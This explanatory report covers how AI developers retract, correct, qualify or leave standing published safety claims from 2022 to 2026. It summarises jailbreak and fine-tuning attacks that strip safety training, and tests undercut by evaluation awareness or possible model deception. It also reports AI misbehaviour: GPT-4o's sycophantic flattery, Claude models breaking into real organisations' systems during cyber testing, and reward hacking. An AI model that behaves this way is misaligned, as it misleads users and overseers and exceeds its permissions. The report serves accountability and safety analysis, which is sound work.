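# How AI developers retract, qualify or leave standing their safety claims when the evidence is undercut

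## Safety claims, undercut evidence and the possible responses

Companies that develop large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, publish documents about the dangers of those models and the precautions they have taken. These documents contain safety claims, which are a developer's published statements that a model, a safeguard or a test result supports a conclusion about risk. An example is the claim that a model cannot give much help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon.

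The evidence behind a safety claim can weaken after publication. Outside researchers may find a way around a safeguard, or the developer may discover that a filter never ran on part of its traffic. Between 2022 and 2026, some developers responded to such discoveries by withdrawing the claim or correcting the document. Others qualified the claim in a later publication, changed the text without notice, or said nothing in public.

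### System cards and risk reports

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, safeguards and reasons for release. Some developers use the older name "model card", which originally meant a short fact sheet about a trained model. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) compared eight release documents from four developers and found that they now serve as a public justification for releasing the model. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 is 124 pages long. Google DeepMind's short model card for Gemini 3 Pro states that the model reached none of the company's critical capability levels, but a separate report defines those levels and gives the assessment, so a correction to one document may not reach readers of the other.

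A risk report is a separate document that argues how large a given risk from a model is, and why. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the current version of the company's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It covers all of Anthropic's models, including those only its staff use, and considers safeguards along with the models' abilities. The policy requires a new report every three to six months, whether or not Anthropic releases a model.

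The February report ends each of its four main parts with a rating. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk that its models help someone make known chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from novel weapons low "but with substantial uncertainty". The sabotage rating rests on a chain of claims, including that tests found no dangerous goals in Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, and that the model could not have deceived those tests. If the claim about deception fails, the clean test results are weaker evidence of safety, even though nobody has seen the model do anything wrong.

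### From a test result to a release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes how the company assessed the model against one of its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. This threshold was then the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company had set benchmark scores below which it could rule this out without further argument. Opus 4.5 roughly reached those scores, so the benchmarks were no longer enough to rule it out, and Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees who used the model heavily. None of them believed it could fully automate such a job. Anthropic concluded from the survey, the benchmarks and staff impressions of the model on long tasks that Opus 4.5 did not cross the threshold.

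The team that ran the tests drafted a report, a second team criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee responsible for carrying out the policy) made the final decision. They released the model with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3.

OpenAI follows a similar procedure. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. But the resulting claim can be of a different kind. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.5 lacked an ability, which would be undermined if the tests were too weak to elicit that ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in the family as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and claimed that the company's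 safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". A way around the filters would undermine that claim.

### False claims and unsupported claims

New evidence may show that a safety claim is false. If a developer states that its model never writes working malware, one working sample from the model refutes the claim. Often, though, new evidence only undercuts the old evidence, meaning that it weakens the old evidence's support for the claim without showing whether the claim is true.

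Anthropic argued in its February report that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research was very low. It relied partly on an internal survey of how staff used the model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk (METR, 2026). The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone.

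METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Its own evaluations since the release of Opus 4.6 had indicated that the model could not do research in key domains, and no public reports had appeared of it automating one. METR objected only to the argument Anthropic gave for the conclusion, and did not claim that the model was dangerous.

### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers make the point exact. Suppose that, before any test, an observer is 80% confident that a model is safe. There is a test that 95% of safe models pass and 20% of unsafe models pass. The model passes. Out of 1,000 models like it, 800 are safe and 760 of those pass; 200 are unsafe and 40 of those pass. Of the 800 that pass, 760 are safe:

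P(safe given a pass) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.95

The pass has raised confidence from 80% to 95%. Now suppose that unsafe models come to pass the test 90% of the time, for instance because they recognise that they are being tested (evaluation awareness). The same pass now comes from 760 safe models and 180 unsafe ones:

P(safe given a pass) = 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.18) ≈ 0.81

Confidence is now only just above where it started. If unsafe models passed exactly as often as safe ones, it would fall back to 80% but no further. Under the original pass rates, however, 40 safe models and 160 unsafe ones would fail the test, so a failure would cut confidence to 20%. Undercutting the evidence moves confidence back towards the prior, its level before the test, while pushing it well below that level takes evidence of danger, such as a failed test.

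How much the undercutting matters depends on what else the observer knows. With a prior of 50%, the pass would raise confidence to about 83%, and the undercutting would lower it to about 51%. Few people would accept 51% as grounds for a release. Developers do not usually publish a prior, and the pass rate of unsafe models is hard to measure because nobody has many models known to be unsafe. The nearest substitute is the "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to see whether their tests detect it. Anthropic included such exercises in the evidence for its February report.

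### The five responses

Suppose a developer writes in a system card that its model refused 99% of requests for weapon instructions. Six months later, outside researchers report that simple rewording of the requests gets around most of the refusals. The developer can respond in five ways.

| Response | Definition | In the imagined case |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | An explicit statement that readers should no longer rely on an earlier claim, result or type of evidence | The developer announces that readers should disregard the 99% figure. |
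| Marked correction | A change to the original document, with a date and a description there, usually in a changelog | The developer adds the rewording result to the card and lists the change on its changelog page. |
| Later caveat | A qualification that appears only in a newer document, while the original stays as it was | In the next model's card the developer notes that the old test used only plainly worded requests. The old card still gives 99%. |
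| Unmarked edit | A change to a published document with no notice of the change | The figure disappears from the online card without a word. |
| Silence | No response found in a stated set of the developer's public documents after a stated search | A dated search of the developer's cards, safety pages and blog turns up nothing on the subject. |

The corrections that developers mark are often trivial. The only entry in the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 corrects "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". But a small edit can change what a company has committed to. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, Anthropic had described an earlier commitment as covering "all future models" above a certain level of capability, and it changed this to "all future frontier models". Anthropic explained in the changelog that this was the wording of the original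 commitment.

In its second risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic wrote that its February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and it raised its rating of the chemical and biological risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, describes this as a "quiet retroactive downgrade". The change counts as a retraction because Anthropic explicitly replaced the old rating, whether or not it also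 changed the February document.

The discovery disproved one premise, that the safeguards covered all the relevant traffic, but it did not show that anyone had been harmed. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran a model over every human message from the period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic nevertheless thought the gap made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". In the terms of the calculation above, the finding lowered the prior as well as weakening the evidence, a possibility the simplified example leaves out.

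The August report contained a second change from very low to low, this one a response to new events rather than a retraction. On its Transparency Hub, a page of model summaries, Anthropic (2026) explains that it raised its estimate of the risk from models behaving in unintended ways because recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. The change does not imply that the February rating was wrong when Anthropic published it.

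### What to ask of each case

Comparing developers fairly means asking the same things about all of them:

- What did the developer claim, about which model, and with what qualifications?
- What weakened the claim, and did it refute the conclusion or only undercut the evidence?
- Did the original document change?
- Did the developer argue for the conclusion afresh, or leave it standing on the old argument?
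- How long did the response take?

Readers can easily overlook which models a safety claim covers. METR points out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the February argument covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which is more capable. A claim about Mythos Preview therefore needs its own evidence, and criticism of the survey does not affect that claim.

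To establish whether a document changed, somebody has to read the two versions side by side, because they can share a title and counting edits does not help much. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), an entry in an outside tracker of company documents, records 251 modified sentences in one update, but many of the edits were to spacing, punctuation and page numbers.

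A new argument matters because a developer can correct a document without giving its conclusion better support. METR based its updated review on the revisions it expected Anthropic to make to the February report, and still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

An account of a case should measure the developer's response time from when the weakening evidence became public or from when the developer learned of it, and should state which. Anthropic published the revised rating on 14 August 2026, about four months after the classifier gap closed in April.

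### When silence counts as a finding

The claim that a developer never responded is nearly always too strong, because nobody can read everything a company has published. Anyone who finds no response should list the places they searched and the date of the search. For OpenAI, the list should include the *Deployment safety* page, which indexes system cards, addenda and updates. For Anthropic, it should include the changelog of the card in question, the cards of later models, the risk reports, the Transparency Hub and the dated log of policy updates. In April 2026, Anthropic recorded in that log that it had clarified two passages after readers flagged them. The date of the search matters because these pages change quickly. Anthropic's scaling policy alone went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

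Developers run into the same difficulty when they search their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of a real organisation during testing. The company had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent. It later disclosed that the search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic had full access to its own logs and still undercounted, so an outsider working from public web pages should expect to miss things too. An outsider can also establish only that a developer has said nothing publicly. The developer may have told a regulator or a customer, or changed the safeguard without announcing it.

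Silence can also be defensible when the original claim was hedged enough to remain true. In the invented example, a developer that had claimed 95% confidence has something to correct once the test no longer counts as evidence, but one that had claimed only "about four in five" does not, because 81% is still about four in five. Some real claims are hedged in this way. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic wrote that its case against the model having crossed the higher threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was "less clear" than the company would like. Samadi recounts that OpenAI cautioned in its card for the o1 model that its evaluations set only a lower bound on the risk, since more prompting or fine-tuning might reveal further abilities. If someone later drew out such an ability by fine-tuning, OpenAI would not need to correct that statement, because the result would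 confirm it.

The defence works only if the hedge covers the weakness that came to light. A general remark that testing is never complete is not enough, because it would excuse any failure. Caveats also do little for readers who remember only the headline claim. OpenAI's card for GPT-4o gave the model an overall risk rating of medium, and Samadi observes that readers of such scorecards may remember the label and forget the method behind it. If the developer stays silent, those readers are left relying on a firmer claim than the one it made.

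## 2022 to 2024: early claims about refusals, fine-tuning and misuse studies

Before releasing ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, OpenAI trained it to refuse requests for dangerous or abusive material. Over the following months, users found jailbreaks, prompts that get around such refusals. Between March 2023 and January 2024, OpenAI and Meta published four safety claims that outsiders soon tested or disputed. Two were about how well models refused, one about keeping those refusals intact when customers retrain a model, and one about biological weapons.

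### The 82% figure for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released with the model in March 2023, claimed that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Its examples of such requests include a plain question about how to create a bomb.

The 82% reduction is relative, so it does not show how often GPT-4 still answered. A fall from 50% to 9% would be an 82% reduction, and so would a fall from 5% to 0.9%. OpenAI plotted the underlying rates in a bar chart but quoted only the reduction in the text. It quoted both rates for toxic language, which GPT-4 produced 0.73% of the time on a public set of prompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

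OpenAI asked more than 50 experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, to attack GPT-4, and used some of their findings as training data. It also used GPT-4 as a grader during training, to reward refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. The company said these measures made bad behaviour harder to elicit, but conceded that "doing so is still possible". It gave jailbreaks as an example and added that monitoring for abuse was also important.

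Four months later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a program that searched for text that, when added to a forbidden request, made a model likely to comply. People had devised most earlier jailbreaks by hand. The researchers ran the search on small open models and found that the text it produced also worked on commercial ones. They reported success rates of up to 84% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% against Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% against Anthropic's Claude. Matt Fredrikson, one of the researchers, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* that nobody yet had a convincing way to stop such attacks.

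The 82% and the 84% are compatible because OpenAI used its own test prompts, while Zou and colleagues used prompts that a program had optimised to defeat refusals. Readers might infer from OpenAI's figure that GPT-4 would also be much safer than GPT-3.5 against a determined attacker. Zou and colleagues' work undercut that inference but did not refute it, because "up to 84%" covers both models together. If, hypothetically, attackers succeeded 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and 60% of the time against GPT-4, GPT-4 would still be safer, but the reduction would be 25% instead of 82%.

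The researchers had shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication. In the statements Metz (2023) collected for the *New York Times*, no company disputed the finding or withdrew an earlier claim. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company was consistently working to make its models more robust, and Anthropic's interim policy head said there was more work to be done. Metz noted that the companies could block the strings the researchers had found, but this would not stop someone from generating new ones.

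OpenAI kept the 82% figure in the version of the technical report dated 4 March 2024, more than seven months after the attack paper. The GPT-4 page on OpenAI's website still displayed it on 13 June 2026, with no correction note, and the sentence was unchanged two weeks later.

There is a good defence of leaving the 82% claim in place. It compares two models, and the web page attributes it to "our internal evaluations" and lists adversarial prompts among GPT-4's limitations. The technical report had also named jailbreaks specifically. But the hedge "still possible" doesn't indicate how often attacks succeed. It is as true of an attack that works once in a thousand attempts as of one that works 84% of the time. OpenAI also repeated the 82% figure on a page about its approach to AI safety, in a sentence that mentions neither internal evaluations nor jailbreaks.

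Later cards gave absolute scores, which are more informative than a single relative figure because they show how often a model fails. OpenAI's card for GPT-4.5, published in February 2025, reported how often the model avoided unsafe answers on several named sets of prompts. GPT-4.5 scored 99% on the standard set and 85% on a more challenging one, where the older o1 model had scored 92%. It scored 71% on the standard set for not refusing harmless requests, which means it was often too cautious.

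This improved the reporting but was not a correction, since OpenAI left the old number in place. After Anthropic tested some of OpenAI's models in 2025, OpenAI also acknowledged room for improvement in several areas, and connected Anthropic's tests of cooperation with misuse to its own efforts to reduce disallowed content. By 2026, OpenAI no longer based its main claim about dangerous misuse on refusals alone. In the GPT-5.6 card, it makes the claim for its safeguards as a whole.

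### Filtering the data for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A business might use it to make a chatbot always answer in German. OpenAI began offering it to customers for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023. The company wrote that, to "preserve the default model's safety features", it would pass customers' training data through two automatic content filters, its Moderation API and a system powered by GPT-4. CIO Dive, a trade publication, repeated this in nearly the same words.

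The plan to filter harmful examples out of fine-tuning data relied on the assumption that only those examples damage a model's safety training. In October 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al.) showed that the filter was weak and that the assumption was wrong.

The researchers wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibited. They gave these to GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 model before and after fine-tuning each, and had GPT-4 score every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20, after which it would follow nearly any harmful instruction. The researchers did this through OpenAI's service, and whatever checks the company was running did not stop them. Fine-tuning on ten other examples, which had no explicitly toxic content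 for a filter to catch, had much the same effect.

A third experiment was the most damaging to OpenAI's assumption. The researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary public datasets that people use to make chatbots more helpful, and this also eroded the safety training, though to a lesser extent. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may partly lose what it learned earlier when it trains on something new, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, or that training it to be more helpful may work against its earlier training to be harmless. Either way, a better filter would not solve the problem, because the dataset contains no bad examples to remove. A company that fine-tuned a tutoring chatbot for schools could weaken the chatbot's refusals without knowing it.

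OpenAI had described a precaution and its purpose without promising that it would work, so its statement is still true when read literally, and a filter that catches some crude attempts is better than none. But the statement was meant to reassure customers, who would naturally read it to mean that a fine-tuned model would keep its safeguards. Qi and colleagues removed most of the support for that reading.

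They told OpenAI about their results before publishing. On 14 June 2026, OpenAI's August 2023 announcement still had the same wording and no note about the finding. The announcement was still relevant, because OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page listed fine-tuning as supported that month. The company may have strengthened its filters, or begun testing models after customers fine-tune them, without amending the old blog post. The standard set out earlier also requires a search of OpenAI's fine-tuning guides and later cards before calling its response silence.

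### Llama 2 and open weights

OpenAI could at least inspect the fine-tuning data, because GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed on its servers. Meta gave up that control in July 2023 when it released Llama 2's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own hardware and fine-tune it on any data they like.

*Llama 2* (2023), the paper that accompanied the models' release, describes the safety tuning of the chat versions at length. Meta had human raters judge the models' responses to about 2,000 adversarial prompts, and it claimed that the chat models generally did better than existing open ones on the helpfulness and safety benchmarks it tested. It cautioned that its standards for judging the content were likely to favour its own models, and said that developers should carry out their own safety testing and tuning before deploying any application.

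Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed the safety tuning for less than $200 using a single graphics processor (GPU). The largest model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two benchmarks. Its scores on two tests of general ability stayed about the same, which matters because a model that had also lost its competence would be much less useful to a criminal. Qi and colleagues got a similar result on the smallest Llama 2 chat model with at most 100 harmful examples, whereas safety tuning uses thousands or millions of data points.

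The computing time needed to remove safety tuning kept falling. *Badllama 3* (2024) reported removing it from the smaller version of Meta's next model, Llama 3, in one minute and from the 70-billion-parameter version in 30 minutes, again on one GPU. The paper estimated that the same job had taken hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023.

Meta's raters judged the model as the company shipped it, and that model did refuse. The later work doesn't show that Meta's measurements were wrong, but it undercuts their use as evidence about what would happen after the release, when people could change the model. Lermen and colleagues concluded that developers should assess the risks of fine-tuning before releasing any weights.

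Meta's defenders also point out that the company released the pretrained versions of Llama 2 without the chat models' safety tuning. Someone who wanted a model that did not refuse therefore already had a starting point, they argue, and stripping the chat version added less to the danger than one might infer from the $200 figure. This answers Lermen and colleagues, but it also means that the safety tuning was never a barrier to deliberate misuse and mainly protected ordinary users of the unmodified chat models. Meta's case for openness rested on other grounds. Metz reports that the company hoped to speed up progress in AI and to understand its risks better.

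Meta also had fewer ways to respond than OpenAI, which can change a filter for all its customers at once. Meta cannot alter copies that people have already downloaded, but it could still have told readers of the Llama 2 paper how easily the safety tuning could be removed. Checking whether it did would require a dated search of its later model cards and use guides.

Researchers now test in advance how models behave with their safeguards removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides tools for doing this with open-weight models. According to its documentation, small changes in the fine-tuning settings have defeated even safeguards that their designers described as tamper-resistant. A developer that reports only the refusal rate of the unmodified model therefore omits a test that others can easily run.

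### GPT-4 and biological threats

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) describes a randomised experiment meant to measure how much GPT-4 would help someone plan a biological attack. The participants were 50 experts with doctorates in biology and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 people could use only the internet and 25 could also use GPT-4. The experts with access to GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard one.

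Each participant worked through five tasks, one for each stage from the first idea to the release of an agent. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks, and graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. The study measured accuracy, completeness and innovation, each on a ten-point scale, as well as the time taken and how difficult participants found the tasks.

| Average gain with GPT-4, out of 10 | Experts | Students |
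|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI found no clear effect on the other three measures. It summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy and said this was too small to be conclusive, because none of the differences were statistically significant.

Whether GPT-4's effect counted as statistically significant depended on the threshold. OpenAI compared the groups separately for each task, measure and level of expertise, and the more comparisons there are, the more likely at least one will appear significant by chance. If GPT-4 made no difference at all, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one "significant" result about 40% of the time. OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests the threshold for each would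 be 0.5%.

A stricter significance threshold makes real effects harder to detect. By a standard approximation, a one-sided comparison of 25 people with 25 others has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.7 standard deviations at the 5% threshold. At 0.5%, the difference has to be almost a full standard deviation for the same chance of detection. OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects. It also disclosed in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had tested total accuracy alone, with no correction.

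Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, focused on the footnote. He argued that Bonferroni is meant for researchers who run many unrelated tests with no hypothesis in mind, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether access to a language model makes people more accurate. Answering that takes one test, and by OpenAI's own account the result would have passed it. Marcus thought the mistake was probably innocent but led OpenAI to underreport the risk. He quoted two unnamed colleagues with statistical expertise who agreed with him.

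Marcus was right that the Bonferroni correction, which suits a search for stray effects, is a poor choice for a safety test, where missing a danger can do more harm than a false alarm. OpenAI made the same point in its discussion. Still, accuracy was one of five measures, and OpenAI did not describe it as the main one fixed in advance. Choosing it after seeing the data would bring back some of the risk of false positives that the correction is meant to reduce. Marcus proposed a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test.

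Some of his other arguments are weaker. He observed that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coin tosses all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the results are not independent, because the same people did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain slightly better biologists, it would tend to do better on every task. He also pointed out that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score on the formulation task, against one of the 25 without it. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favour about 17% of the time.

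His best argument, which does not depend on Bonferroni, is that failing to find a significant effect does not show that the effect is small, whereas the words "at most" set an upper limit. Suppose that the experts' average accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a figure invented for illustration. The 95% confidence interval around the gain of 0.88 would then run from about 0.03 to 1.7 points, so the data would be compatible with almost no help and with nearly twice the help that OpenAI observed. Whether 1.7 points would still be "mild" depends on how much help is dangerous, and OpenAI wrote that it did not know how to set that threshold.

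OpenAI had disclosed nearly every weakness that Marcus attacked. It published the footnote, called the study a starting point and concluded that GPT-4 without refusals "may increase experts' ability to access information" about biological threats. It also noted that information alone is not enough to make a weapon. Press coverage left out much of this. Two days after the study was published, Werdmuller (2024) relayed a report that GPT-4 gave people only a slight advantage over the internet, under the headline *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*. The headline presented an uncertain estimate of how much the model helps as a confident estimate of how likely it is to help.

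On 17 June 2026 the study's page had no note about the criticism, and the overview had not changed since AI Singapore reposted OpenAI's text in February 2024. Marcus complained that OpenAI had not named its significance test, but the appendix now specifies one-sided t-tests and a second method. Either he overlooked the passage or OpenAI added it later, and the page has no changelog to show which.

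OpenAI's position on biology changed with its later models. In June 2025 Fortune reported that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level for biological weapons. OpenAI wrote that it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. By the time of the GPT-5.6 card, it based its claim about biology on its safeguards rather than on the models' limits. These later judgements concern more capable models, so they do not show that the 2024 estimate for GPT-4 was wrong. However, OpenAI now had less need to prove that a model's help was mild, because it applied the safeguards without waiting for that proof.

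## 2025: edited cards, addenda and the first changelogs

OpenAI left its early claims about GPT-4 in place for years. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic began to revise or supplement their safety documents within hours or months of publication. Five of these changes are well documented. They range from a sentence that OpenAI deleted without explanation to corrections that Anthropic listed on the second page of a card.

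### The missing sentence in the GPT-4.5 card

OpenAI (2025) wrote in the system card for GPT-4.5, dated 27 February 2025, that the model was "not a frontier model", meaning it was not at the leading edge of AI capability. Fortune (2025) reported that the company deleted the line hours later "for reasons unclear".

The line classified the model rather than reporting a test result, and no new evidence had undercut it. OpenAI had justified it in the same paragraph by saying that GPT-4.5 did worse than three other OpenAI systems, o1, o3-mini and deep research, on most of the company's tests for dangerous abilities. Whether a model with those results counts as "frontier" depends on the definition. In *GPT-4.5*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argued that it was a frontier model, partly because the public had never been able to try a bigger one. OpenAI's risk ratings stayed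 the same, and in June 2026 its web page for the card still showed the original PDF's ratings of medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy.

Whether OpenAI considers a model "frontier" can affect whether it publishes a safety report. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson, quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), explained that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model". OpenAI had earlier applied the same label to GPT-4.5, then its largest model, and withdrawn it. GPT-4.5 got a card anyway, but the withdrawal is relevant to anyone trying to work out which models OpenAI thinks need a safety report.

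OpenAI deleted a sentence from the GPT-4.5 card that called the model both "not a frontier model" and the company's largest language model. In June 2026, OpenAI's page for the card carried no notice of the change. Fortune and Lambert knew about the deletion because they had seen the first version, and Lambert linked to a copy. The reason was most likely harmless, perhaps that somebody at OpenAI noticed the sentence would confuse people. But the page would look the same if OpenAI had deleted a bad test result. A dated line saying "we removed a sentence about the model's classification" would have let readers know which kind of change it was.

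### A GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour raised safety concerns, including about mental health. On 27 April the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

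On 29 April, OpenAI blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback, according to the excerpt in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum. The blogger Willison (2025) called this first explanation "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which he compared to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

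In this second account, published on 2 May, OpenAI explained how the behaviour had probably arisen. During reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

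OpenAI's offline evaluations, which it runs on prepared sets of questions before a launch, "generally looked good", especially those for behaviour. In A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. But none of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests measured sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and its staff had discussed the risk. The evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI overrode them because of the good test results and later admitted that "this was the wrong call".

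The A/B tests were worse than uninformative about sycophancy if users tend to prefer a flattering model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of candidate updates are not sycophantic. Users prefer 70% of these to the current model, and they prefer 90% of the sycophantic ones. After a good A/B result:

P(not sycophantic given a good result) = (0.80 × 0.70) / (0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 0.76

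The good result has lowered confidence from 80% to 76%. If unsafe models pass a test more often than safe ones, anyone who takes a pass as reassurance is misled, and running the test on more users would not fix this.

OpenAI had published no safety claim about this update that it could retract. The company describes its safety testing in system cards only for big launches, and it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It admitted that its release notes had lacked information. It also withdrew some of its trust in A/B tests, promising to block launches on the strength of qualitative signals even when those tests looked good. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality would be grounds for blocking a launch. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy, invite some users to try certain updates early, and list known limitations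 when it announced updates. It kept both A/B tests and offline evaluations, and planned to improve them.

OpenAI published this post a week after the rollout and was unusually frank in it about who had overruled whom. Outsiders can't check all of the account, because the post doesn't include scores for the offline evaluations that looked good. It would also have been hard for OpenAI to say nothing, since users had seen the flattery for themselves. Users of a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 chatbot in 2023, by contrast, were unlikely to notice that its refusals had weakened.

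### The October addendum to the GPT-5 card

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it noted in the system card that it was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. In August 2025, it acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. On 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, and on 27 October it published the results of the new benchmarks in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

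The addendum compares the 15 August and 3 October versions of the default model. OpenAI had built two new tests, one for responses that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and one for unsafe responses to people who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. Language models graded the responses, and the score is the share that broke none of OpenAI's policies.

| Share of responses within policy | 15 August version | 3 October version |
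|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health (new test) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Self-harm, user states an intention | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, user asks for instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

The August version therefore broke OpenAI's policies in nearly three out of four responses on the mental health test. The tests did not exist when OpenAI launched that version, so the company ran them on it later. OpenAI had no obvious need to publish this baseline and could have announced only the new model's score of 0.926.

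OpenAI cautioned that these are not error rates for ordinary use, because it had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This makes the low baseline less alarming but the improvement harder to interpret. A new model could beat the old one on these prompts without being safer in general, because its failures might fall on different prompts. The rise from 0.273 to 0.926 is probably too large for this to explain all of it, and scores on the older self-harm tests improved too. Still, the scores imply that policy failures fell by about 90% on the mental health test and 95% on the emotional reliance test, while OpenAI estimated that undesirable responses fell by 65–80% overall.

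The update had small costs elsewhere. On a set of short factual questions, the share of hallucinated answers rose from 0.49 to 0.52.

The addendum, a new document published ten weeks after the model it describes, is closest to a later caveat. It retracted nothing, since OpenAI had already warned in August that its benchmarks were inadequate, but it quantified that warning. It left the August concern about long conversations largely untested, because it does not break down any results by length. OpenAI came closer to testing this for its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), when it ran extended conversations between the model and simulated users about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It graded every reply in these conversations, whereas its standard tests graded only the last one.

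### Claude Opus 4 and the impossible tasks

Anthropic's first major correction of this period concerned reward hacking, in which a model meets the literal requirements of a task without doing what the user wanted. For instance, a model asked to write a program that passes a set of tests might simply insert the answers the tests expect.

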